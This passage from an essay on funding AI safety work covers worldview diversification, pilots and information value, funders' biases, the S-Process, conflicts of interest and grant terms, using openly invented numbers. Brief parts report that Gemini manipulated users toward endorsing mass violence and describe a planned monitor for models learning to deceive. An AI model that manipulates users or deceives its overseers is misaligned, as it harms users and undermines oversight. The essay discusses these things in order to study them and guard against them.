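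DiGiovanni's argument also doesn't support refusing grants, since refusing one has unforeseen consequences too. Its practical lesson is that when a grant's expected benefit is small and depends on a long chain of guesses, the funder should prefer a grant with a shorter chain, because considerations nobody has thought of could easily reverse the case for the first.

### Splitting the money between worldviews

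A funder who can't choose between two views of the world can fund work based on each. *Worldview Diversification* describes how Coefficient Giving divides large sums among four "worldviews", which are sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One prioritises measurable gains in health and income, another the prevention of global catastrophes, another scientific and technological progress, and the last includes animals' welfare. Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing the money is that no common scale exists for comparing the worldviews, and its other argument is that the best opportunities under any one of them run out.

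In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky put rough numbers on this second argument. He guessed that in areas such as AI risk, giving ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one grant achieves 5 units under the best and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting ten grants of that size into the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while putting one into each achieves 5 + 9 = 14. The argument fails if one worldview is hundreds of times better than the rest. It may also be weaker for AI safety now, since Karnofsky was thinking of tens of millions of dollars a year and the field can use far more.

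Karnofsky's calculation assumes that the grants don't interfere with one another. Money for malaria nets rarely undoes a campaign for hens, but grants based on opposite views about AI can undo each other. The invented figures below show two pairs of grants, where each grant looks good on one view of delaying AI and bad on the other.

| Grant | Effect if delay lowers risk | Effect if delay raises risk |
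|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause | +27 | −27 |
| Campaign against a pause | −27 | +27 |
| Both campaigns | 0 | 0 |
| Planning for a longer wait | +30 | −5 |
| Planning for a sudden arrival | −5 | +30 |
| Both plans | +25 | +25 |

The two campaigns cancel out because one delays AI by as much as the other speeds it up, so funding both achieves nothing, whichever view is correct. The two plans also have opposite signs, but they affect different things. On either view, the good done by one plan exceeds the harm done by the other by 25 units. Before splitting money between opposing views, a funder should add up the effects of the grants under each view.

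Real disagreements are often more like the second pair. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous grantmaker, calls research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems "somewhat likely to backfire horribly". Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research to work on this and other problems. The grantmaker would rather fund mathematical theory that might apply to superintelligent systems. A donor could fund both kinds of research without one undoing the other, since proving a theorem doesn't stop anyone from monitoring a model.

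Partial cancellation is harder to notice. In 2025 Coefficient Giving launched a fund to accelerate economic growth and technological progress, as Cari Tuna mentions in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. If some of the fund's grants made power plants easier to build, AI companies might get their data centres sooner, which would offset some of the time other grants had gained. The effect may well be tiny, but staff who assess each worldview's grants separately wouldn't look for it.

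In his other argument, Karnofsky imagines people with different values who must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will have it. They would probably agree that whoever gets most of it should give some to the others' causes. On his figures, the rich person's own cause would still achieve half as much with only a tenth of the money. By the same reasoning, they would probably also agree that the person with the money should avoid projects the others consider disastrous, even if that person thinks them mildly good. A funder could apply this within AI safety by rejecting grants that score slightly above zero on one reasonable view and far below zero on another.

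*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* objects that fixed budgets only approximate doing the most good. If one budget buys a unit of risk reduction for $1 million and another pays $3 million for the same reduction, moving $3 million from the second to the first gains a net 2 units. The essay recommends estimating the value of the last dollar in each area and moving money until those values are equal. This is right for budgets with a common measure, as two AI safety budgets should have, but it doesn't answer Coefficient Giving's claim that some values have no common measure.

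### Paying to find out

Just as a funder can pay for a study of a law before a campaign, it can pay for a small pilot before making other grants. If a pilot revealed for certain whether the 60/40 grant would help or harm, the funder would go ahead only after good news, and the expected effect would rise to

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 units.

Without the pilot, the risk reduction is 12 units, so the pilot is worth up to 48 units. A funder who pays $1 million for each unit could spend up to $48 million on the pilot, counting staff time and the dollar value of any harm it does.

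Few pilots are conclusive. In every hundred projects, a pilot that is right 80% of the time gives a positive result for about 48 of the 60 good ones and 8 of the 40 bad ones. Going ahead only after a positive result has an expected effect of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 = 38.4 units, compared with 12 without a pilot, so the pilot is worth up to 26.4 units.

Waiting for the result also makes it more likely that transformative AI will arrive before the project can affect it. The last column below shows how likely this must be for the funder to do better by making the whole grant at once. It assumes that a late project does neither good nor harm.

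| Chance that the pilot is right | Expected effect after the pilot | Most the pilot is worth | Chance of being too late above which funding now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 80% | 38.4 | 26.4 | 69% |
| 60% | 16.8 | 4.8 | 29% |
| 55% | 12 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, the pilot is so unreliable that the funder should go ahead even after a bad result. Because the pilot can't change the decision, it is worth nothing, and any delay it causes is a loss. Before commissioning a study, a funder should decide what result would lead it to reject the grant, and skip the study if no result would.

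The table shows a stronger case for waiting than many people who expect AI soon would guess. With a pilot that is right 80% of the time, the funder should wait unless the chance of being too late is more than two in three. Delay puts little at risk because the grant's expected effect is only 12 units. If a project would certainly lower risk by 60 units, the funder would learn nothing by waiting, and a 20% chance of being too late would reduce the expected benefit by 12 units.

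Tuna's example of a harmful delay is closer to that second case. In the Stanford interview, Tuna regrets how slowly Coefficient Giving acted on lead poisoning. It identified the problem in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more research, while lead irreversibly damaged children's brains. Work to reduce lead exposure was very unlikely to harm children, so more research could show how well a grant worked but was unlikely to show that it was harmful. Funders of disputed AI projects can learn more from further research, and they risk doing more harm if they act too soon.

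A pilot campaign can show whether politicians will listen, but not whether the law would lower catastrophic risk. The funder needs research on the law itself to judge that, which is one reason Open Philanthropy supported GovAI. A pilot can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. For example, ten researchers testing a new training method on a small model may discover and then publish the improvement that the funder was worried about.

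Other people may also react to the inquiry. In the simplest theory, free information can't make a decision worse on average, since a person can ignore it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this guarantee can fail when actions change the probabilities of the outcomes, as they often do when several parties respond to one another. For example, a funder that tests a campaign in one state may give the industry a year to organise in the others.

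### Choosing a response

A funder's decision should depend mostly on how large the possible harm is, whether anybody could reverse it, and whether the funder can learn the sign in time. Harm is large if it could outweigh most of the good the funder's other grants are likely to do. It is reversible if ending the project ends the harm. The funder learns the sign in time if the answer comes before the harm is done and while the project can still be useful.

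Being able to stop a project helps little if nobody can tell that it is doing harm. For example, a funder could at any time end a programme that places safety researchers at AI companies, but surveys of job titles wouldn't show whether the programme was doing harm. Such a grant needs nearly as much caution as an irreversible one.

The table's recommendation for the most dangerous cases is to use a pessimistic estimate, meaning the worst odds a well-informed person could reasonably defend. At a 54% chance of success, the 60/40 grant already does net harm, so it fails this test. A grant with a 60% chance of lowering risk by 300 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 120 passes, since it would still do good if the chance of success were only 30%. The funder should be just as pessimistic about declining a grant, because rejecting the only serious attempt to prevent some catastrophe may be more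 dangerous than funding it.

| Possible harm | Reversible? | Can the funder learn the sign in time? | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Yes | Fund it if it clears the bar, and check results before renewing | A short course whose graduates are easy to follow |
| Small | Yes | No | Fund it if it clears the bar, without further study | A regular meeting of safety researchers |
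| Small | No | Yes | Fund the work, but decide what to publish after seeing the results | Research on a narrow training method |
| Small | No | No | Fund it if it clears the bar on a pessimistic estimate | A public statement by scientists |
| Large | Yes | Yes | Start small, pay in stages and agree on what would end the grant | A new organisation that tests AI systems |
| Large | Yes | No | Fund it only if it does good on a pessimistic estimate, and pay for better evidence | Placing safety researchers at AI companies |
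| Large | No | Yes | Wait for a private pilot or study before making the main grant | A training method that could improve every model |
| Large | No | No | Decline it unless it does good on a pessimistic estimate, and look for a version without the main danger | A campaign for a pause with no conditions for ending it |

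## How funders' judgments go wrong

Every response in that table depends on someone's estimate of what a grant will do. Even honest, careful funders make some errors that an outsider could predict, and most of these errors make a grant look better than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a funder assesses ten proposals, each of which would lower catastrophic risk by 3 units. Its estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 units. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.1 units, so a funder who picks that proposal will expect about twice the reduction it gets. With 100 proposals, the highest estimate will average about 8 units.

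A funder who picks the proposal with the highest estimate tends to pick one they have overestimated, even if their estimates as a group are unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Relying on intuition doesn't help, since the proposal that feels best is also likely to be overrated.

In AI safety, a funder may overestimate a grant's net benefit because it missed some of the harm. For example, two training methods might each do 10 units of good and 8 units of harm. If the funder notices the harm from only one of them, it will estimate a net benefit of 2 units for that method and 10 for the other, and fund the one whose harm it missed.

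Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from what a typical proposal of the same kind is worth, called the prior, and to move only part of the way from there towards the estimate:

corrected value = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior), where *w* = *V* / (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the true values of such proposals, and *E* is the variance of the funder's errors. In the invented examples below, the true values have a standard deviation of 2 units, so *V* is 4.

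| Proposal | Prior | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | *w* | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another year of a well-studied fellowship | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| A new research programme | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| A general training method | −1 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The research programme has a higher estimate than the fellowship but a lower corrected value, because the funder knows much less about it. Training methods like the one proposed usually do slight harm, and a rough estimate that this one is mildly good (+2) isn't enough evidence to outweigh that.

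The prior is the weak point, because a funder would normally base it on the results of similar past grants, and few AI safety grants have results that anyone can express in units of risk. The formula also assumes that true values follow a bell curve, while hits-based giving depends on a few projects being far better than the rest. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay written for a new grantmaker, argues that most of the value comes from such projects. Moving $1 million from a project at the funding bar to one that is ten times as good gains the equivalent of $9 million, while correctly approving a project at 1.5 times the bar gains $500,000.

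If projects that good are common enough, the funder should correct very high estimates less than the formula does. But an estimate of "ten times the bar" usually comes from multiplying several guesses, so it can also be wrong by a large factor. If the funder corrects the multiple on a logarithmic scale, with *w* at one half and a typical project exactly at the bar, the project is worth √10 (about 3.2) times the bar, and the gain is $2.2 million. The funder should still want to find it, but the gain is only about a quarter of what the original estimate implied.

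A funder can recognise the curse when its grants turn out worse than it expected on average, especially in the fields it knows least. A single case is weak evidence, because some estimates rise when they are revised, as Open Philanthropy's staff found with their estimate of the return on the statin trial.

### The unilateralist's curse

A similar error can arise when several funders look at the same project. Suppose a project would raise risk by 1 unit, and five funders assess it independently, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each approves the project if it estimates that the project would reduce risk, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one approves. With ten funders, that chance rises to 82%.

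When any member of a group can act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one with the most mistaken estimate, even if everyone means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It can affect grants because an applicant can go from funder to funder and needs only one to say yes.

Giving every funder a veto would prevent this, but it would also block most good projects. The table uses the same errors and compares a project that raises risk by 1 unit with one that lowers it by 1.

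| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets none |
|---|---|---|
| One funder alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five | 18% | 0.3% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Five funders who act separately almost never miss the good project, while a single dominant funder misses it about one time in six. With projects of these two sizes, five separate funders do better than one as long as fewer than about 27% of the projects are harmful.

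Averaging works best in the table because the five funders' errors partly cancel out. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended that people in this position share their evidence and decide together or, if they can't, act as they think the group would. A funder can also raise its own standard without consulting the others. If each of the five approves only projects it rates above about 0.8 units, the harmful project is funded 16% of the time, the same as with a single funder, but the good one goes unfunded only 1.5% of the time.

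All of these figures rest on the assumption that funders make independent errors. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's money, and according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of them with billions to give. Five funders who all follow one adviser in effect make a single decision, so they are less likely to fund a harmful project than five independent funders, and more likely to miss a good one.

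A dominant funder may also reject a project for reasons unrelated to its merits. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures stopped funding some of Coefficient Giving's areas altogether, and a project in one of those areas can't regain that funding with better evidence. If applicants begin changing their plans to suit one funder's tastes, it is a sign that the field depends too much on that funder.

### How the S-Process combines judgments

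The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives several evaluators influence over the same pool of money through its S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Habryka's platform Lightcone Commons, which opened to applicants in 2026, uses a version of the S-Process.

1. Evaluators draw their curves for the value of each extra dollar to an application, and software spends each evaluator's budget wherever the next dollar is worth most.
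2. Each funder draws similar curves for the evaluators. A funder might trust Alice most with the first $1 million, and after that trust Alice and Bob equally.
3. Everyone can see where the money would go, argue about it and revise their curves before the funders commit.

Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that when two people want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one of them wants to give the project more, that person pays the rest alone.

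In an invented example, Ana has $200,000 to grant and Ben has $100,000. Both like a monitoring project best, but Ana would fund it only up to $90,000 and Ben up to $150,000. Ana's second choice is a fellowship, while Ben's is a new training method that Ana thinks would raise risk.

| Project | Ana pays | Ben pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, first $90,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
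| Monitoring, next $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Fellowship | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Training method | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Without Ana, Ben would have spent his whole $100,000 on monitoring. By paying for part of it, Ana has freed $10,000 of his money for a training method she thinks is harmful. This is called displacement. She can withdraw her own money from monitoring, but her low opinion of the training method doesn't let her stop Ben from funding it.

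SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that all of them like, as its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains. This works well against the danger of a dominant funder, since an unusual project needs only one champion. But it does little about the unilateralist's curse, because it works much like the "any one of five" row in the table, except that the champion can spend only their own share of the budget.

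A summary of the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement* suggests that the 2019 round included some form of veto, but Lightcone Commons has none. Habryka wants funders who strongly disagree to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of whatever they all like. Criticism can work as well as a veto if it reaches the funder championing a grant in time and that funder is willing to listen. SFF's evaluators revise their curves after discussion, whereas an evaluator on Lightcone Commons may take part without ever talking to another.

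The S-Process also only partly protects against the optimizer's curse. An evaluator who is too optimistic about every project can't direct more money as a result, because the funders decide how much each evaluator directs. But an evaluator who overestimates one project will still fund it, since the software doesn't average the evaluators' opinions. The estimates are also hasty. Zvi reports that SFF's evaluators in the 2026 round were expected to spend about 30 hours on over 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent more, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time. On Lightcone Commons he can skip fields he doesn't know, which should improve his estimates.

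Lightcone Commons normally pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The fee attracts people who couldn't otherwise spare the time, but it also gives them a reason to please funders and no financial reason to tell a funder to give less.

The platform could let evaluators mark a project as harmful and explain why. It could still allow the grant but require funders to read the objection first. In the example, Ben would learn of Ana's worry before he paid, and Ana would have a record to point to if she turned out to be right.

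### Adverse selection and one-sided evidence

When a promising project has not been funded, other funders may have overlooked it, or may have rejected it for good reasons. Such rejections create adverse selection, meaning that the projects still available are worse than average. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose half of all proposals are good, and another funder refuses 20% of the good ones it examines and 80% of the bad ones. If the other funder has certainly examined a proposal and refused it, the chance that it is good falls from 50% to

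(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

If there is only a 50% chance that the other funder has examined a proposal, and the proposal has no funding, it has a 40% chance of being good. If the chance that the funder has examined it is 20%, the figure is 47%. So when grantmakers are too busy to examine most proposals, a lack of funding is much weaker evidence against a project.

Funders who pursue counterfactual impact too eagerly risk adverse selection. They look for projects that would get no money elsewhere, and many of those projects do not deserve funding.

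A good account of what a funder might miss is *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, by Linch (2023), who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund. In one anonymised case, an academic proposed what sounded like a new approach to safety, but a scientist in a nearby field told Linch that it was a common line of research. In another, the application was full of buzzwords and had endorsements from the community, but Linch and several colleagues couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Other cases involved credible evidence of plagiarism, or earlier grants that had produced nothing.

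Other funders or private donors later paid for many of these projects. Several donors told one of Linch's colleagues that they had funded a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would also fund it, but more slowly. In several of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

Linch also describes a case where caution was the mistake. While Linch was looking into mild concerns about an applicant, another grantmaker funded the project, apparently without making the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the concerns came true. When the fund refused an application, it was usually because the grantmakers thought the likely results weren't worth the money, not because of misconduct or danger.

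The obvious remedy is to ask other funders what they know, but few do so routinely. A grantmaker at Manifund, a platform for small grants, commented on Linch's post that it had checked with other funders on about 2 of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them. He thought checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000, but that the delay might not be worth it for smaller ones.

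Private checks can also spread one person's mistake. Another commenter objected that applicants can't answer criticism they never see, and that grantmakers might all defer to the same subjective opinion. Linch agreed that funders shouldn't share some things, including the bare fact that an application fell below one funder's bar, but thought they should share what an outside expert had told them about the originality of the work, or how good an unpublished result was. This seems right, because a second funder can weigh such information for itself. Funders should also write down their own estimates before they ask, so that the estimates stay independent.

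Even a funder with no competitors gets most of its evidence from the applicant. Applicants know far more than the funder about what could go right, and 80,000 Hours warns that they may skew the data to improve their chances. They also have little reason to investigate capability spillover, because listing the companies that could use their results might hurt their application. If the only evidence about harm comes from the applicant, the funder will usually underestimate the harm.

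Grantmakers try to correct for this by talking to the applicant's former colleagues and to neutral experts. If a project might speed up AI, the funder should ask one of those experts, someone who has built AI products, to make the best case against the grant. The essay for new grantmakers adds that funders shouldn't reward people for waiting until a project is urgent to bring it to them, because that leaves no time to check anything.

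### Conflicts of interest

A funder can also misjudge a grant because the right answer would cost it money or friends.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. He and Tuna had already moved it into a non-profit vehicle, so its value now affects only how much they can give away. They own no part of OpenAI.

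Their financial stake in Anthropic was small in 2025, at about 2% of the $21 billion in Moskovitz's personal fortune and the couple's foundation, but it has probably grown a great deal since then. Reputation may still bias them more than money does, because it would be embarrassing to conclude that a company they had helped to start had raised catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI Foundation has a much stronger financial interest. At the March 2026 valuation, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it $1.3 billion, more than the minimum it planned to spend that year. Similarly, a 1% fall from Anthropic's listing price would cut about $1.1 billion from the value of the shares its co-founders have pledged to give away. Employees still waiting to sell their shares have a personal reason to avoid anything that would lower the price.

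The money can affect these donors' judgment even if they are honest. The net effect of a grant depends on guesses, such as how much risk a lost day adds, and a donor can lean towards the convenient end of a reasonable range without noticing. People who have worked at an AI company for years also tend to have friends there who believe it does good.

Personal ties, like shares, can create this pressure, as Holden Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI show. Applicants also flatter grantmakers. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that compliments are hard to believe when they may be a response to the grantmaker's power. Zvi expects wise new donors to worry that they won't be able to have normal friendships and conversations once people know they are giving money away.

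But much of the field's work would not exist without money from AI investors, and some of that money reaches the AI companies' harshest critics. Tallinn and Moskovitz were to supply about $15 million of the roughly $24 million that funders had tentatively offered for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The evaluators for that round include Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book about superintelligent AI together. The two investors can still decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator, but people who wanted to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to fund a process that includes these evaluators.

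Tallinn also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and has given three reasons for it. First, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors. Second, his giving grows with his wealth. Third, it is more necessary if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his AI investments do well.

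The first reason is convincing about the money but less so about Tallinn's endorsement. If venture capitalists would have bought the same shares, his purchase gave Anthropic little extra and moved the profits to somebody who spends them on safety. But he acknowledges that having investors who cared about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and he hesitated because he worried that investing would signal approval. Looking back, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

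Critics reply that investors find it harder to speak out against a company they have backed. These critics would have preferred the safety community to agree not to help another company of this kind get started. Nobody can show how that would have turned out, but the difficulty of speaking out is a real drawback, and a funder can't remove it by giving the shares away later.

A funder with a stake in an AI company can check for bias by comparing how it treats proposals that would restrict that company with how it treats similar proposals that would restrict the company's rivals. It can also ask outside reviewers to judge a few proposals with the company names swapped. Staff who own shares in an affected company or have close friends there should stay out of the decision. If the funder itself owns the shares, it can give part of its budget to outside evaluators for a fixed number of years,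 so that they keep their influence even if they approve something that hurts the share price.

### Mission hedging

Tallinn's third reason is a form of mission hedging, which the economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out in a 2017 paper. Charitable foundations often avoid shares in companies whose work they oppose, but Roth Tran argued that a foundation might do better to buy more of those shares. When the companies prosper, the harm they do tends to grow, and the shares give the foundation more money when it needs it most.

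In the invented example below, a funder has $100 million to invest before making grants, and AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. AI shares and a broad fund have the same average return. Each $1 million of safety grants lowers risk by 3 units if progress is fast and by 1 unit if it is slow.

| Investment | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | Average risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
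| Broad fund | $110 million, 330 units | $110 million, 110 units | 220 units |
| AI shares | $200 million, 600 units | $20 million, 20 units | 310 units |

The AI shares average 90 units more than the broad fund because they pay when money does more good. If $1 million instead lowered risk by 1 unit under fast progress and by 3 under slow progress, the broad fund would still average 220 units, but the AI shares would average 130.

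It isn't clear which case is closer to the truth. Fast AI progress makes the danger more urgent, but it leaves less time for research and training to have any effect, and funders may not have enough grantmakers to spend the extra money. Moskovitz, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and thousands of AI company employees will probably also all have more to give at once if progress is fast, so one more dollar will achieve less than it would after a crash.

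The case for mission hedging is stronger for a lone funder than for one joining a field whose money already depends on AI. A new donor may do more good by keeping money outside AI, so that groups like METR and Redwood can keep working through a crash in AI investments.

The argument also supports owning AI shares more than it supports funding AI companies. Somebody who buys shares from another investor on the stock market gives the company no new money directly, whereas Anthropic could spend the $124 million it raised in 2021. In the example, the funder should reject even a profitable investment if it would speed up AI enough to raise risk by more than 90 units.

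Hedging also makes a conflict of interest worse, since it works only if the funder owns enough AI shares to make a difference. A funder that hedges should have one person manage the investments and others choose the grants. It could also decide in advance to sell a fixed fraction of its AI holdings each year, which would build up a reserve for a crash without requiring anyone at the funder to stop believing in the company.

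## Setting terms and checking results

A funder who likes a proposal but worries it could do harm can change the grant before deciding. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers choose between money the grantee can spend on anything, money for only part of its work, and a promise of more if it reaches certain milestones. They can also offer to fund the same team for a different project. Terms like these improve a grant's net effect if they reduce its harm by more than they reduce its benefit.

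### What each term can do

| Term | Harm it addresses | What it costs | Can the funder enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money only for named work | Capability spillover from the grantee's other projects | The grantee can't move money when its plans change | Partly, because accounts don't show what the grantee would have spent anyway |
| Payment in stages | A project that continues after signs of harm | Staff time at each stage, and employees who can't plan ahead | Yes, until the last payment |
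| Review before publication | A method that every company could copy | Delay, and fewer people who learn from the work | Only with the grantee's cooperation, since nobody can recall a published result |
| Limits on company money | Dependence on a company, or its early access to results | Lost income and computing credits | Yes for payments in the accounts, but not for informal promises |
| A seat on the board | Decisions that depart from the project's safety aims | The director's time, and the reputation the funder lends | Weakly, since a director usually has one vote |
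| An agreed exit | A sudden closure that sends staff to AI companies | Money for winding down | Yes, if the funder sets the money aside at the start |

A grantee can comply with a spending restriction and still use the grant to free its own money for other work. Suppose a laboratory already plans to spend $600,000 of its own money on monitoring AI systems, and a funder gives it $1 million for monitoring only. The laboratory can spend the whole grant on monitoring and move its own $600,000 to a new training method, so the grant would add only $400,000 of monitoring. The funder could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to spend at least $1.6 million on monitoring in total.

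Staging often means a small grant followed by a larger one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research, found its technical quality hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement. It later recommended $3.75 million over three years for general support, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed one line of MIRI's work very positively. It remained sceptical of the research as a whole but now saw a better case that the research might turn out to be extremely valuable.

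That review settled the funder's doubt about quality. Capability spillover needs a different test, because excellent work can spill over more than mediocre work. If the milestone is two published papers, the funder releases more money at the point when companies have learned something useful from the research.

A funder can also ask for money back. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in that round and expected up to $220,000 to be returned. Repayment limits the funder's financial loss but doesn't undo any harm the grant caused.

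A publication rule needs a named reviewer, a deadline and a default decision if the reviewer misses it. The rule should cover only methods that make AI systems more capable. A funder with a general power to block publication could suppress criticism of a company it has invested in, and the public would lose the main benefit of independent investigators like METR.

The dispute over FrontierMath shows what terms a funder could set on company money. The funder could require grantees to disclose company payments before work starts and to get any limits on the company's use of the results in writing, instead of relying on a verbal promise as Epoch did. It could also allow access to a company's models but forbid payment for the work, since safety researchers often need access more than money.

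Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board with its 2017 grant. A director learns about problems early but owes a legal duty to the organisation, which may conflict with what the funder wants. A funder can instead help a grantee recruit independent directors. Alex Lawsen of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of targeted headhunting, especially for board roles.

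Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety in October 2023, enough for about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. The Center found other funding and continued its work. A funder that leaves because a project is harmful should pay only for salaries while staff look for other jobs, since a year of general support would pay for another year of harm. The funder should also agree with the grantee at the start on the grounds for leaving, because grantmakers report that some grantees were shocked to lose their funding even after a warning.

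### A worked example

Suppose a team asks for $6 million over three years to build a tool that monitors a language model during training and warns when the model starts learning to deceive people. The tool might also identify training data the model no longer needs, which would let companies train models more cheaply. The figures here are invented.

The funder expects the tool to lower catastrophic risk by 12 units, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't work. There is a 25% chance that the savings bring powerful AI one day closer, which adds 27.4 units of risk at the rate used earlier. Otherwise the tool brings powerful AI only about an hour closer and adds 1.4 units. Without any terms, the net effect is

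12 − (0.25 × 27.4 + 0.75 × 1.4) = 12 − 7.9 = +4.1 units.

The funder offers $1.5 million for the first nine months, during which the team works on small models and publishes nothing. The agreement sets three triggers:

- **Second stage:** the funder pays the other $4.5 million if an independent tester finds that the tool catches at least 70% of the deceptive habits planted in models the team has never seen.
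- **Publication rule:** if the tool cuts the computing needed to train a small model by more than 2%, two outside engineers have 21 days to decide what the team may publish. If they miss the deadline, the team can publish everything except the part about training data.
- **Stop condition:** if the saving is more than 10%, or the team breaks the publication rule, the funder pays three months' salaries and nothing else.

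| What happens | Chance | Response | Net effect (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool saves little computing | 75% | Continue and publish | +10.6 |
| It saves 2% to 10% | 15% | Continue, but keep the training part private | +4 |
| It saves more than 10% | 5% | Stop, though departing staff may spread the idea | −1 |
| It saves little on small models but a lot on large ones | 5% | None, because the team has already published | −15.4 |
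| Average | | | +7.7 |

Assuming the extra reviews and delay take away 1 unit of benefit, the grant is worth 6.7 units with terms and 4.1 without them. Most of the remaining danger comes from the last case, in which the test on small models gave the wrong result. The funder could reduce this danger by repeating the computing test on a larger model before the team publishes. The 70% milestone mainly protects the funder's money, since a tool that doesn't work does little good or harm.

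But restrictions can drive away the best applicants, who tend to have other offers and may not wait while a funder negotiates terms. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

In the example, if a team that refuses the terms would do nothing else of consequence, the terms are worth offering when the chance of acceptance is above 61% (4.1 / 6.7). If the team would instead join an AI company and raise risk by 5 units, the chance has to be above 78%. The funder can improve the odds by asking the team which terms it would accept before making a final offer.

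Funders can sometimes learn from an applicant's refusal to accept a term. A team that secretly plans to sell its tool to AI companies has more reason than most to reject a publication rule. But a good researcher may reject the same rule because earlier reviews took months. Funders should therefore attach a term only when they can name the harm it prevents. A publication rule for a careers workshop, for example, would annoy the organisers without preventing any harm.

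### Substitutes for measuring risk

Nobody can observe how much a grant changed the probability of a catastrophe, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the grant lowered the risk or raised it. Funders have to use substitute measures, each of which can mislead them.

| Substitute | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adopts the work | Safer systems, or a better product | The company might have made the change anyway |
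| Papers on making AI more capable cite the work | Capability spillover | Researchers cite work they didn't need, and companies may use work without publishing anything |
| Where staff went | More people in safety work, or more in product teams | People who left the field are harder to trace, and nobody knows where they would have gone otherwise |
| A policy change that officials trace to the work | Influence on government | Several groups may claim the same change, and the change may raise risk |

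The safety research organisation FAR.AI is a good example of adoption. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly to do so. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described what followed in its account of a $500,000 grant for more of this work. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The specific finding and the measured change make it likely that FAR.AI made a difference, but they don't show how much a less manipulative Gemini reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

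A funder should choose at least one substitute measure that would get worse if the grant did harm, because the numbers of papers, meetings and graduates can all rise whether a project lowers risk or raises it.

### Recording the odds of harm

Before paying, a grantmaker should write down the probability that the grant will raise risk overall and the evidence that would change it. For the monitoring tool, the table implies a probability of 10%, from the two cases with a negative result. Suppose the grantmaker also writes that a leading AI company has a 60% chance of using the tool to choose training data within two years if the grant is harmful, but only a 5% chance if it isn't. If a company does so, the probability of harm becomes

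(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 57%.

If no company does, it falls to about 4%. The grantmaker should write this down beforehand because two years later it would be easy to report the company's use of the tool as a success.

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff could add predictions to their case for a grant, and usually scored them when the grant came up for renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the funder's causes. They had scored 743 as true or false, and another 487 were overdue for scoring.

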